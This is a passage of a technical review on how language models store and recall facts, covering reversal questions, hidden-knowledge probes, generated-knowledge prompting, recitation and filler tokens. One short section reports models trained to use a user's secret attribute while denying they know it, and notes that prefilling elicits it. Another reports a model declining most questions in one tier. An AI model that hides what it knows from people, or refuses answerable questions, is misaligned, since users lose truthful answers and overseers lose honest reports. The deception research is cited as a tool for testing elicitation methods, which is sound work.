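Page visits are also a rough measure of how often a fact appears in a model's training data. Li tested models on the names and founding dates of institutions, landmarks and places listed in Wikidata. For the most prominent ones, models gave the right name 73% of the time on average but the right year only 47% of the time. For the most obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Li's explanation is that a text about a famous bridge nearly always names it but seldom says when it opened. A popular page can therefore contain rare facts, so rarity may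 matter more than comparing pages by visits would show.

### Reversed questions

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues reported that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer "What is B?" Many researchers took this to mean that the model had learned the link in only one direction. If so, a model that fails to name Oasis when asked about the Boardwalk is missing the link from the Boardwalk to Oasis, even if it can name the Boardwalk when asked about Oasis.

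Twelve of the 13 models that Calderon and colleagues tested did worse on reversed questions than on forward ones. GPT-5, for example, passed both reversed questions for 74% of the facts it encodes, and the forward questions for 82.9%. In the multiple-choice versions, nine models did better on the reversed questions and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that models hold the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer in one of them. They found similar results when they included facts that a model didn't encode, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people with people.

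This shows that the model has enough information to recognise the answer, but not that it has stored the fact separately in the reverse direction. One of the multiple-choice questions asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three people from Friends Again, and offers Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model that can only recall the bassist when given the band could still answer by checking each option for Paterson, but an open question gives it no list to check.

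Reasoning cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2. The same two explanations are possible. The model may use a backward link that it couldn't use without reasoning, or it may list some bands and check each one in the forward direction. Either way, the failure is in practice one of recall, because the weights hold enough information for the model to find the answer. The results don't settle whether Berglund and colleagues were right about how models store that information.

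### Answers that never come out

The encoding tests look for a context in which the model produces a fact. Gekhman and colleagues looked instead for facts that a model can recognise internally but doesn't produce at all. They measure knowledge by how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones:

K = right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all right–wrong pairs

The paper's question about who makes the Volvo B58 bus has two right answers and four wrong ones, so there are eight ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. K is the share of these pairs in which the right answer scores higher. When the score is the probability that the model generates the answer, the right one scores higher in three pairs, so K is 0.375. When the score is the probability that the model replies "True" when asked to check the answer, that rises to five pairs, for a K of 0.625. The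 probe, which uses the model's internal state, scores the right answer higher in all eight, for a K of 1.

The first two scores are external because they use only the model's token probabilities. The probe's score is internal. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external one.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about who someone's spouse was, who made a product, which label an artist recorded for and who wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 64% of the questions, the answer in the answer key did not come up, so they added it. They compared the probe with three external scores: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True".

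The probe did better than all three for every model and question type. Its average K was 40% higher than that of the best external score (for example, 70% of pairs ranked correctly instead of 50%). The advantage was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. Asking the model to check an answer was always the best external method. As in the multiple-choice result for reversed questions, models were better at recognising a right answer than at producing one.

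For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. Excluding questions where the model had produced the right answer in different words lowered this to 7.2%. Sampling more answers therefore has limited use. The models got 21.2% of the questions right when they always took the most likely token. Accuracy rose to 23.7% when the probe chose among the 1,000 samples, and would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

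Gekhman and colleagues' results call for caution. They used only one wording per question and compared the probe with only three external scores, although their definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score. A better prompt might bring out some of the facts that seem hidden. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model may be able to state such facts, but only in the right context. If so, nobody would need access to the model's internal states to retrieve them.

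The other concern is that the probe may have learned something about typical answers, as trained prompts do, after training on about 2,000 other questions of the same four types. This is less worrying because the right answers in its training were the model's own most likely answers, while the wrong ones came from sampling that favoured less likely tokens. If anything, this should have taught the probe to prefer answers the model readily produces over answers it never gives. A useful further check would be to add wrong answers that the model had also never produced, and see whether the probe still picked out the right one.

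### How much fits in the weights?

Li's work starts from the opposite assumption, that storage is the limit. Nobody can work out the year in which an obscure museum opened from general principles, so a model has to store it, and earlier studies estimated that models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual information per weight. To measure this capacity, Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. The hardest ones include questions about computer scientists with only a few dozen citations. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, the results followed the formula

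accuracy ≈ 0.159 × log₁₀(number of weights) + constant

so a model with ten times as many weights answered about 16 percentage points more of the questions correctly. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although they have improved quickly on reasoning tests. Even the strongest models answered only 22% to 28% of the hardest questions.

Li also ran the formula backwards to estimate the sizes of closed models, but the estimates were unreliable. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion weights to about 1.5 trillion, which they didn't consider reliable either. Li replied that AI agents had produced the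 paper in about four days, without any review, and agreed that the method could not yet give reliable sizes for closed models. The revised version gives GPT-5.5 a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion weights. But the finding that newer models know no more than older ones of the same size held up in every check Sturb and LawrenceC ran.

Li's results are compatible with those of Calderon and colleagues because the two tests cover different facts. WikiProfile uses facts from the openings of Wikipedia articles, which developers very probably include in their training text. A model may store nearly all of these facts and still lack most of those needed to answer Li's hardest questions. The claim that the strongest models encode 95% to 98% of facts therefore applies to fairly prominent facts, not to everything a user might ask about.

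The effect of reasoning fits this explanation. Across 30 pairs of models, reasoning raised accuracy on Li's questions by an average of only 2.3 points, with changes from −11 to +17.3 points. Some models did worse, probably because they declined to answer more often when reasoning. The benefit was largest on questions of medium difficulty and disappeared on the hardest ones, as expected if the models had few of those facts to recover.

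However, Li's test uses only ordinary questions, so it can't distinguish a missing fact from one that is out of reach. Larger models might score higher partly because they are better at recall. The WikiProfile results for the Gemma 3 family suggest this, since the share of encoded facts that a model can recall without reasoning rises from about 6% for the 1B model to about 47% for the 27B model. Calderon and colleagues say that scaling doesn't necessarily improve recall, because recall failures do not become less common in the larger Gemma models. But those models also encode far more facts, so they have more opportunities to fail.

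To find out how much of Li's trend comes from storage, researchers could turn the same obscure questions into encoding tests by showing each model the text in which the fact first appeared. If the gap between large and small models stayed the same with the text, storage would be the better explanation.

### Facts that a model withholds

A model may also fail to state a fact because it was trained to decline. On Li's questions, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. In the fifth of the seven tiers, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, and 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. The newer model seems unlikely to have lost that much knowledge, and Li attributes most of the difference to its greater caution. A refusal doesn't show whether the model knows the answer, but Li's scoring counts it as ignorance, so a cautious model's score is a lower bound on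 what it knows.

When a model fails to give an ordinary fact, researchers can't be sure whether it has the knowledge. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to use a piece of information, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it when asked directly. One effective way to elicit the secret was to write the first few words of the model's reply and let the model continue. These models had no trouble using the information, so they are a poor guide to why a model can't recall a bassist's name. They are more useful for testing elicitation methods, because the researchers know in advance what there is to find.

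## How does a model use knowledge that it writes out first?

When a model holds a fact but fails to use it, one remedy is to have it write down relevant facts before it answers. Factual statements that a model writes and that are then used as input for an answer or another task are called generated knowledge. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, developed a simple version that needs no training or documents. They tested it on questions about common sense and school science, such as how many wings penguins have, rather than on obscure names and dates.

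### From twenty statements to one answer

The method uses one model to write statements and another to answer the question, though the same model can do both. In most of the experiments, GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, wrote the statements and a version of T5 with 11 billion weights answered.

GPT-3's prompt contains an instruction, five example questions with a helpful statement for each, and the new question. One example question is "penguins have ___ wings", and its statement is "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird." Liu and colleagues deliberately avoided "Penguins have two wings", because they wanted statements that supply a step of reasoning rather than the answer itself. The rest of the method works as follows:

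1. GPT-3 writes M = 20 statements, k₁ to k₂₀, by sampling from only the most probable tokens at each step. The program discards blanks and repeats.
2. The program puts each statement in front of the question q, so that q₁ is k₁ followed by q, and so on. It also keeps the plain question as q₀.
3. For every version of the question, the answering model computes the probability of each possible answer a.
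4. Each answer keeps the highest probability that it reached under any version, and the answer with the highest score wins:

chosen answer = argmax over a of [ max over m = 0, …, M of p(a | q_m) ]

The probabilities in step 3 come from the answer's tokens. The model adds up their log-probabilities and then scales the results so that the listed answers share a total of 1:

s(a | q) = Σ log p(aᵢ | a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁, q)

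p(a | q) = exp s(a | q) / Σ exp s(a′ | q)

where aᵢ is the i-th token of the answer and the last sum runs over all the possible answers a′.

One of the questions is "the word children means [M] or more kids", where [M] marks a missing number. From the question alone, T5 gives "one" a probability of 0.37 and "two" 0.35, so it gets the answer wrong. When GPT-3's statement "The word child means one kid." is put in front of the question, the probability of "two" rises to 0.91. This is well above the 0.37 that "one" got from the question alone, so "two" wins. The statement mentions "one" but not "two", so T5 still had to infer that "children" is the plural.

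### How much do the statements help?

The statements helped most when the answering model had no extra training for the task:

| Test | Answering model | Without statements | With statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumerSense (missing numbers) | T5 | 64.05% | 72.47% |
| QASC (school science) | T5 | 44.89% | 55.00% |
| CommonsenseQA | T5 | 39.89% | 47.26% |
| QASC | T5 fine-tuned on question answering | 76.74% | 80.33% |
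| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (true or false) | T5 fine-tuned on common sense | 70.2% | 73.03% |
| CommonsenseQA | T5 fine-tuned on question answering | 85.18% | 85.34% |

The gain in the last row is negligible, and putting random sentences in front of the questions did slightly better, at 85.42%. To find out what produced the larger gains, Liu and colleagues gave the untuned T5 other kinds of text from GPT-3. These scores come from the development sets, so some differ from those above:

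| Text placed before the question | NumerSense | QASC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 48.2% | 39.9% |
| Random sentences | 68.5% | 49.4% | 21.8% |
| Continuations of the question | 70.5% | 55.8% | 42.5% |
| GPT-3's own answers | 73.0% | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Generated statements | 78.0% | 58.3% | 47.3% |

On QASC, letting GPT-3 continue the question produced 7.7 of the 10.2 points gained. Much of that gain may come from having any text on the right topic, although a continuation can also contain facts.

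The results also depend on which model one compares with. When GPT-3 answered the questions itself, after seeing five examples, it scored 66.1% on QASC and 71.6% on CommonsenseQA. On both tests it would have been better to ask GPT-3 directly than to have it write notes for the untuned T5. These experiments therefore show that one model can pass useful information to another, which is not quite the same as drawing more knowledge out of a single model. The better evidence for that is a run on NumerSense in which GPT-3 used its own statements and gained 9.0 points. (Why a model should benefit from reading facts that it already held is a separate question.)

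Retrieved text compared better with generated statements when it fitted the questions more closely. On NumerSense, sentences from Wikipedia and a collection of general facts raised T5's score by only about one point, to 65.10%, far less than the statements did. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, Google's search snippets gave a score of 73.3%, about the same as the statements. On QASC, the retrieved text was the very facts used to write the questions. It raised the untuned T5 to 76.9%, compared with 58.3% for the generated statements, so GPT-3 often failed to write the needed fact.

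Adding statements helped up to about 20 per question, after which accuracy on QASC began to fall, perhaps because the extra statements brought in more errors. Larger writing models produced more helpful statements. On NumerSense, statements from the largest GPT-3 improved T5's score by 10.5 points and those from a version with 6.7 billion weights improved it by 5.0, while those from versions with 1.3 billion and 0.4 billion made no significant difference. Smaller answering models gained more from the statements than larger ones did. With GPT-3's statements, the smallest T5 matched a T5 with 3 billion weights that had none.

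### Why a confident answer can rest on a false statement

The rule for choosing an answer uses whichever statement makes the answering model most confident, whether or not that statement is true. One question is whether part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others. Without help, the model gives "yes" a probability of 1.00. With the statement "The player with the lowest score wins", it gives "no" a probability of 1.00. The rule selects "no", the right answer, by a margin too small to show in two decimal places. A false statement could presumably reverse a confident answer in the same way.

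To see how often this happens, Liu and colleagues had two experts judge statements from NumerSense and QASC. The experts rated 83% as factually correct, 72% as helpful and 13% as harmful. A statement counted as harmful if it contradicted the right answer or supported a wrong one. The experts did not know how each statement had affected T5, and they agreed moderately well.

These figures cover only the GPT-3 statements that were selected in step 4 and that changed T5's answer, either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The sample contained up to 50 such statements from each test. Liu and colleagues also looked at statements that were not selected, and found them slightly less accurate and less helpful.

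The experts judged 93% of the statements that corrected an answer to be helpful, but only 21% of those that spoiled one. Given that 72% were helpful overall, the share x of statements that corrected an answer must satisfy

0.93x + 0.21(1 − x) = 0.72

which gives x ≈ 0.71. So roughly three in ten of the sampled statements had turned a right answer into a wrong one. The experts called 39% of those harmful, and 86% of these harmful, misleading statements were false. That suggests that factual errors do most of the damage, but with at most 100 statements in the sample, the 86% refers to only about a dozen.

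A false statement can easily decide the answer because it can be more direct than a true one. The experts' instructions include the question "a game of chess may have ___ outcomes" and the statement "A game of chess has two outcomes." The right answer is three, since a game can be a draw, but the statement leads almost inevitably to "two". If 19 true statements each gave "three" a probability of 0.7 and this one gave "two" 0.95, the answer would be "two".

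Adding up the probabilities from all the versions would let the 19 outweigh the one. Liu and colleagues tried this on QASC and got 56.3%, compared with 58.3% for their own rule. Multiplying the probabilities gave 55.9%. A plausible reason for the lower scores is that many statements are irrelevant, and both alternatives give them the same weight as the useful ones.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TSGP*, choose a statement before any answering takes place, by how closely it relates to the question. They describe their measure as mutual information, but the formula they print is

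log [ p(statement | question) / p(question) ]

The bottom part is the same for every statement, so the formula picks the one the model was most likely to write. This stops a statement from being chosen merely because it leads to a confident answer. However, a model is also likely to write a popular misconception, so the method doesn't test for truth either. It did work with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and is much smaller than GPT-3. When GPT-2 XL wrote statements for itself, its score on CommonsenseQA rose from 32.3% to 45.5%. So a small model's statements may help a weak model even if they add nothing for a stronger one.

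### Questions, passages and whole documents

The idea of adding text from a language model to a question is slightly older than generated-knowledge prompting. *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk* (Shwartz, West and colleagues, 2020) has the model generate both further questions and their answers. For a puzzle about which of two graduates took longer to find work, the researchers might supply the beginning of a question, "What is the purpose of", which the model could complete with "the internship?" The model then completes a matching answer, "The purpose of the internship is", perhaps with "to help people find jobs", which might help with the puzzle. As in the method of Liu and colleagues, each possible answer gets the score from the added text that supports it best.

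Self-talk limits what a model can write because someone has to choose suitable openings for each task. With models from the GPT-2 generation, self-talk raised accuracy from 63.4% to 69.5% on questions about using everyday objects and from 50.6% to 58.0% on questions about time, but lowered it from 34.0% to 26.9% on CommonsenseQA. That drop was probably due in part to the model that wrote the knowledge. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 write from the same openings and T5 answer the questions, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 39.9% to 45.4%, close to the 47.3% they got with their own prompts.

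Shwartz and colleagues also asked people to judge added sentences that had corrected a wrong answer, including some taken from knowledge bases. People judged about 60% to be factually correct, but only 40% to be helpful. The rest may have worked by adding words that made the right answer more probable, without giving any reason for it. So if a model's answer becomes right after it has written something, that is weak evidence that it used the content.

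The other two main related methods deal with factual questions and have the model write longer texts. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces RECITE, which has the model recite a passage before answering, much as a student asked for the tenth decimal of π might recite the digits up to that point. The model is shown a few questions with relevant passages. It then writes 20 passages for the new question and gives an answer after each one, and the most common answer is chosen. A false passage gets no extra weight for being persuasive, but a misconception that keeps coming up can still win the vote.

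Sun, Wang and colleagues tested RECITE on Natural Questions with four models, and it raised every model's score by about 3 to 4 points. Codex, an OpenAI model, rose from 31.5% to 35.8%. RECITE voted among several answers while the baseline gave a single direct answer, so voting may account for some of the gain. A fairer test used HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several articles, and gave each method 20 attempts. Google's PaLM scored 26.5% with recitation and 23.7% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

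The recited passages still helped less than a passage known to contain the answer. On the first 1,024 Natural Questions, Codex scored 49.3% with such a passage and 33.2% with the top result of a simple keyword search, which was slightly less than it scored with its own recitations. UL2, a weaker model, scored 41.0% with the passage containing the answer, 16.3% with the search result, and 14.2% with its recitations.

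An analysis of UL2 on TriviaQA shows where recitation fails. The model got 53.4% of the questions right. For 21.1%, none of the 20 passages it wrote contained the answer. For another 19.8%, at least one attempt ended in the right answer, but that answer lost the vote. In individual attempts, UL2 answered correctly 81% of the time when the passage contained the answer and 21% of the time when it didn't. About a quarter of its right answers did not come from the passage it had written.

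More random sampling gives more varied passages but also more mistakes. To get around this, Sun, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM to write a heading first, such as the title, section and paragraph number of a Wikipedia article. They sampled different headings but had the model write each passage with its most probable tokens. This raised PaLM's score on Natural Questions from 28.7% to 32.2%, though the fine-tuning itself may have helped.

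Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate rather than Retrieve*, went further and replaced the search engine altogether. Their method, GenRead, asks a model to write a background document and then to answer from it. They used InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and compared its own documents with retrieved ones:

| Document given to InstructGPT | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
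|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 57.5% | 18.6% |
| Written by InstructGPT | 28.0% | 59.0% | 24.6% |
| Found by Google | 28.8% | 58.8% | 20.4% |
| Found in Wikipedia by a retriever trained on these tests | 29.1% | 53.8% | 20.2% |

A generated document addresses the question directly, while a retrieved one may only touch on it. For the question of which city had Zeus as its patron, the retriever found a sentence about the Olympic Games being held at his sanctuary at Olympia. InstructGPT wrote that Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia, which is much easier to use, though such a direct statement is just as easy to use when it is wrong.

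The advantage shrinks as the number of documents grows, because a model tends to repeat itself. Yu and colleagues reduced the repetition by sorting earlier question-and-document pairs into groups and drawing the prompt's examples from a different group each time. On Natural Questions, the first generated document then contained the answer 48.0% of the time, compared with 44.6% for the first retrieved document. With 20 documents of each kind, at least one retrieved document contained the answer 79.5% of the time, compared with 74.5% for generated documents.

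Retrieved and generated documents also complement each other. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to answer from ten documents. Its average score over the three tests was 55.7% with retrieved documents and 57.1% with generated ones, and combining them added another 4.4 points. They also tried generated documents in fact-checking and dialogue. Only the largest InstructGPT wrote documents that worked better than the retrieved ones, and writing ten documents took about 3,000 times as much computation as searching an existing index.

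Yu and colleagues examined 100 answers to questions from Natural Questions. They found 49 right and blamed 29 of the other 51 on the questions or the answer key. They attributed eight errors to hallucinations. In one, the document stated that Will Byers dies in the first episode of *Stranger Things*, and the answering model repeated it, although the right answer was Benny Hammond. As in the check by Liu and colleagues, this count doesn't measure how many documents contained falsehoods, since a document can contain one that doesn't affect the answer.

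### Training a model to write useful facts

None of these methods teaches the writing model which facts are worth writing down. Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022), in *Rainier*, trained a small T5, with 0.77 billion weights, to do this. It first learned to imitate statements from a GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for statements that helped a second, frozen model to answer multiple-choice questions. The reward was

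r = ½ [ tanh(lead with the statement) − tanh(lead without it) ]

where the lead is the right answer's score minus that of the best wrong answer, and the function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. A statement that turns a clearly wrong answer into a clearly right one earns nearly +1, and one that does the opposite earns nearly −1. A penalty for drifting too far from the imitated statements kept the text readable.

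Rainier's statements raised the frozen model's average score from 55.1% to 60.4% on five tests used in training, slightly more than GPT-3's statements did (59.5%). They also helped other answering models, which suggests that Rainier had not just learned wording that worked on one model. On four tests that it had not trained on, however, its statements raised the average only from 39.6% to 41.5%, while GPT-3's raised it to 45.0%. Both stages of training were needed for the full gain, since the score on the first five tests was 57.0% with imitation alone and 53.7% with reinforcement learning alone, which was lower than without any statements.

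Three experts judged 64% of Rainier's winning statements to be true and 25% false, and could not decide on the rest. They considered 58% helpful and 24% harmful. This looks worse than the 83% true and 13% harmful that Liu and colleagues reported for GPT-3, but the tests and samples were different. The reward does not directly favour truth. In a multiple-choice test, a false statement that points to the right option gets the same reward as a true one.

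*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to factual questions in a stricter set-up, using a more recent method called VAKE. The model receives a question and up to ten retrieved facts, written as triples. The researchers remove every triple that contains the right answer. For example, if a question asks where a film's director was born, the remaining triples may name the director but not the birthplace. The model has to write the missing triples itself, and a frozen copy of the original model then answers from the enlarged set.

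For each question, the model being trained writes eight different sets of triples. Each set gets a reward that depends mainly on how closely the frozen model's answer matches the right one, and training makes the model more likely to write sets with above-average rewards. Because the question, the retrieved facts and the frozen model stay the same, any change in the answer must come from the inserted triples. In a second stage, the model learns to reason and answer by itself, without inserting triples.

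Ying and colleagues compared VAKE with RECITE on two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. All methods received the same retrieved triples. The table shows average accuracy on three tests used for training, and on four others after training on HotpotQA only:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, training tests | Qwen2.5-7B, other tests | Qwen3-8B, training tests | Qwen3-8B, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
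| Direct answer | 24.4% | 27.6% | 26.4% | 28.9% |
| Reasoning, no extra training | 24.0% | 29.7% | 26.1% | 39.3% |
| RECITE, no extra training | 28.2% | 38.2% | 30.9% | 37.2% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with reasoning | 27.1% | 32.5% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| VAKE, first stage, with inserted facts | 31.3% | 33.9% | 33.2% | 36.2% |
| VAKE, both stages, with reasoning only | 33.1% | 38.9% | 34.5% | 41.4% |

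VAKE's full version has the best averages in this table, but RECITE does well for a method from 2022 that involves no training. On the four other tests, RECITE is within a point of VAKE for Qwen2.5-7B, and it is ahead on Natural Questions, 34.8% to 33.2%. It also beats the version of VAKE that inserts facts. For Qwen3-8B, VAKE scores higher on all four of those tests, and RECITE falls slightly behind the model's ordinary reasoning mode. A separate instruction to recite may add less for a model already trained to reason.

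The retrieved triples might have helped by reminding the model of related facts. To test this, Ying and colleagues also removed them on one of the training tests, 2WikiMultihopQA, so that Qwen2.5-7B had to write all its triples from the question alone. It scored 24.2% before training and 30.0% after the first stage, so the method doesn't depend entirely on retrieved triples.

### Are VAKE's inserted facts true?

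Ying and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each inserted triple on 2WikiMultihopQA could have come from the retrieved ones. It judged that between 80% and 96% could not, depending on which of six Qwen models inserted them. This is good evidence that the models were not just copying or rephrasing their input, but an invented fact would pass this check as easily as a real one. Inserting facts generally improved the answers. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, even though it had one of the highest shares of triples judged not to come from the input, at 95.0%.

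The paper's abstract describes over 80% of the inserted triples as factual, but the main text sorts them only by source and doesn't report how many were true. The improved answers offer some indirect support for the abstract's claim, because these questions have no list of options, and a false triple is much less likely to lead to the right name than in Rainier's multiple-choice tests. But this supports only the triples that led to right answers. The first-stage version of Qwen2.5-7B still got about two thirds of the answers on this test wrong, and the triples inserted for those questions may be much less reliable.

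In a further check, Ying and colleagues took only triples that were true and did not come from the input, hid one part of each, and asked models to restore it. Untrained Qwen models with up to 72 billion weights restored the object less than 27% of the time, while the trained model with 7 billion weights did so 35.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that training improved access to facts already in the weights. However, the test favours the trained model because it had written these triples, and it still failed to restore the object in nearly two thirds of them. Testing the models on facts from an independent source, such as Wikidata, would remove that advantage.

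## Why does writing or reasoning first help a model recall facts?

Reasoning helps a model answer factual questions like "Who is the author of this book?", but the reason is less obvious than in mathematics, where each line supplies a result that the next one needs. The book question has no such steps, and the model's notes come from the same weights as its answer. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many facts that a model encodes but can't recall directly. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, report a similar benefit on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, got 60.1% right with reasoning and 45.2% when they forced it to leave its reasoning empty.

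They also found that models don't reason about facts as well as they could. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised scores by another 0.8 points on average across four models and two tests. On mathematics problems, the same words slightly lowered the scores of three of the four models, perhaps because developers had already trained them to reason well about mathematics.

### Does reasoning reach new answers?

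*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to explain the benefit. They compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. The weights are the same in both modes, so stored knowledge can't explain any difference. They tested the models on SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and on 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions set covered the same four kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book, as the hidden-knowledge experiments in *Inside-Out*.

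Reasoning might only make fairly likely answers more likely, or it might produce answers that the model almost never gives without it. To find out which, the researchers used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. They drew n = 100 answers to each question in each mode. If c of them are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the 100 are all wrong. For a question with five right answers out of 100, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%.

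If reasoning only favoured answers that were already likely, the gap between answering with and without it should close as k grows, because the model would eventually produce those answers without reasoning. Studies of mathematics and programming have usually found that the gap closes, though they mostly compared models before and after training. On the factual questions, reasoning did better for every model on both tests, and the gap often widened with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k at higher values of k.

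Lucky guesses can also raise pass@100, especially on the SimpleQA-Verified questions that ask for a year. EntityQuestions gives better evidence because the researchers chose question types with very many possible answers.

Better recall is a more likely explanation for most of the gain than breaking complicated questions into parts. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions take a single step. Reasoning did not help clearly more with the questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning, although there were too few of these for a precise comparison.

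### What "Let me think." can do

One possible reason is that writing first lets the model do more computation before it answers. Each extra token adds internal states that the model can use when it writes the answer. If this is why it helps, meaningless text could help too.

Gekhman and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced its reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer again. These are the shares of questions it got right with a single answer:

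| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None (reasoning off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The comparison is approximate because the last row leaves out 25 questions from the first test and 39 from the second. Filler still seems to provide about three quarters of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified and a larger share on EntityQuestions. The researchers attribute most of the benefit of reasoning to its content, but they base this on the whole range of k. The content appears to add rather little when only the model's first answer is used.

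Some of the improvement could come from the reasoning mode itself, for instance if Google had trained the model more in that mode. To check this, the researchers also tested "Let me think." written only once. Repeating it gave consistently better results, so length matters as well. On SimpleQA-Verified, however, results improved only up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and declined at 4,096 and beyond.

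In one example, Gemini was asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning. The reasoning consisted only of restating the question and planning a web search that the model couldn't run. Repeated filler also produced 2018, but a single "Let me think." produced a wrong answer. Because answers are sampled randomly, this one question illustrates the effect but is weak evidence for it.

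*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that filler text (dots, numbers or letters) helps several open-weight models with tasks that start from a recalled fact, such as adding two recalled numbers. The filler helped when it came between the question and the answer, but not when it came before the question. This fits the idea that filler gives a model room for extra computation, since a model can't work on a question it hasn't read yet. However, these tasks also involve a calculation, and the filler may help with that rather than with recall. Studies from 2022 and 2023 found no benefit from filler, so the effect may depend on how developers train newer models.

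*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that adding filler improved multiple-choice scores by up to 12.4 points, with gains mostly in small models. The kind of filler mattered a great deal. Using more than 64 padding tokens, which normally fill empty space in a batch of inputs, severely hurt performance in every model but one.

### How one fact leads to another

A model's reasoning text, often called a trace, rarely contains a derivation when the question is simple. Gemini's traces mostly consisted of possible answers, search plans or related facts. Psychologists have long held that thinking of one concept helps people recall related ones. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in models, and call it factual priming.

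To test this, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the facts from each trace. They removed facts that only repeated the question, and any statement that linked the question to the right answer or to the model's own answer. They gave the remaining facts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, either as extra context with reasoning turned off or in place of its own reasoning with reasoning turned on. For comparison, they used meaningless text of the same length.

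The facts worked much better than the meaningless text in both modes. With reasoning off, the short list of facts recovered most of the gain in pass@k. On EntityQuestions, replacing the reasoning with the list worked as well as full reasoning and used far less text.

Their main example is the question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" With reasoning off, Gemini incorrectly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed ten kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave Gemini the remaining facts with reasoning off, and it again answered Birendra. When they gave it meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

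Listing the first nine kings helps the model recall the tenth, but it can also help with counting by showing the model exactly where to continue. The EntityQuestions results are more convincing evidence of better recall because finding a book's author doesn't involve counting.

More generally, the lists may have revealed the answer, because the filter kept facts that mentioned the right answer without linking it to the question. When the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the benefit shrank but remained well above that of meaningless text. The choice of facts could still be a clue, because a model that has already thought of the right author may then recall facts that fit that author. Testing the model with related facts from an encyclopaedia, chosen by someone who doesn't know the answer, would rule this out.

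### What happens when the facts are false?

If true facts help a model find the answer, false ones might mislead it. Gekhman and colleagues checked every extracted fact in 100 traces per question, using Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search. They discarded traces with no facts or with facts that the checker could not settle. Traces with only true facts led to the right answer much more often than traces with at least one false fact:

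| Test | Only true facts | At least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These figures overstate the harm, because a question about an obscure subject is likely to produce both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared traces containing a false fact with traces containing only true facts for the same question. They used only questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and left out those where both kinds were always right or always wrong. They plotted each question's success rate with a false fact against its success rate with only true facts. A line fitted to the points had a slope of 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where 1 would mean no difference.

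If the line passes close to the origin, a slope of 0.84 means that a question with a 50% success rate when the facts are true has a success rate of about 42% when some are false. This drop is much smaller than the one in the table, so question difficulty accounts for much of the original gap.

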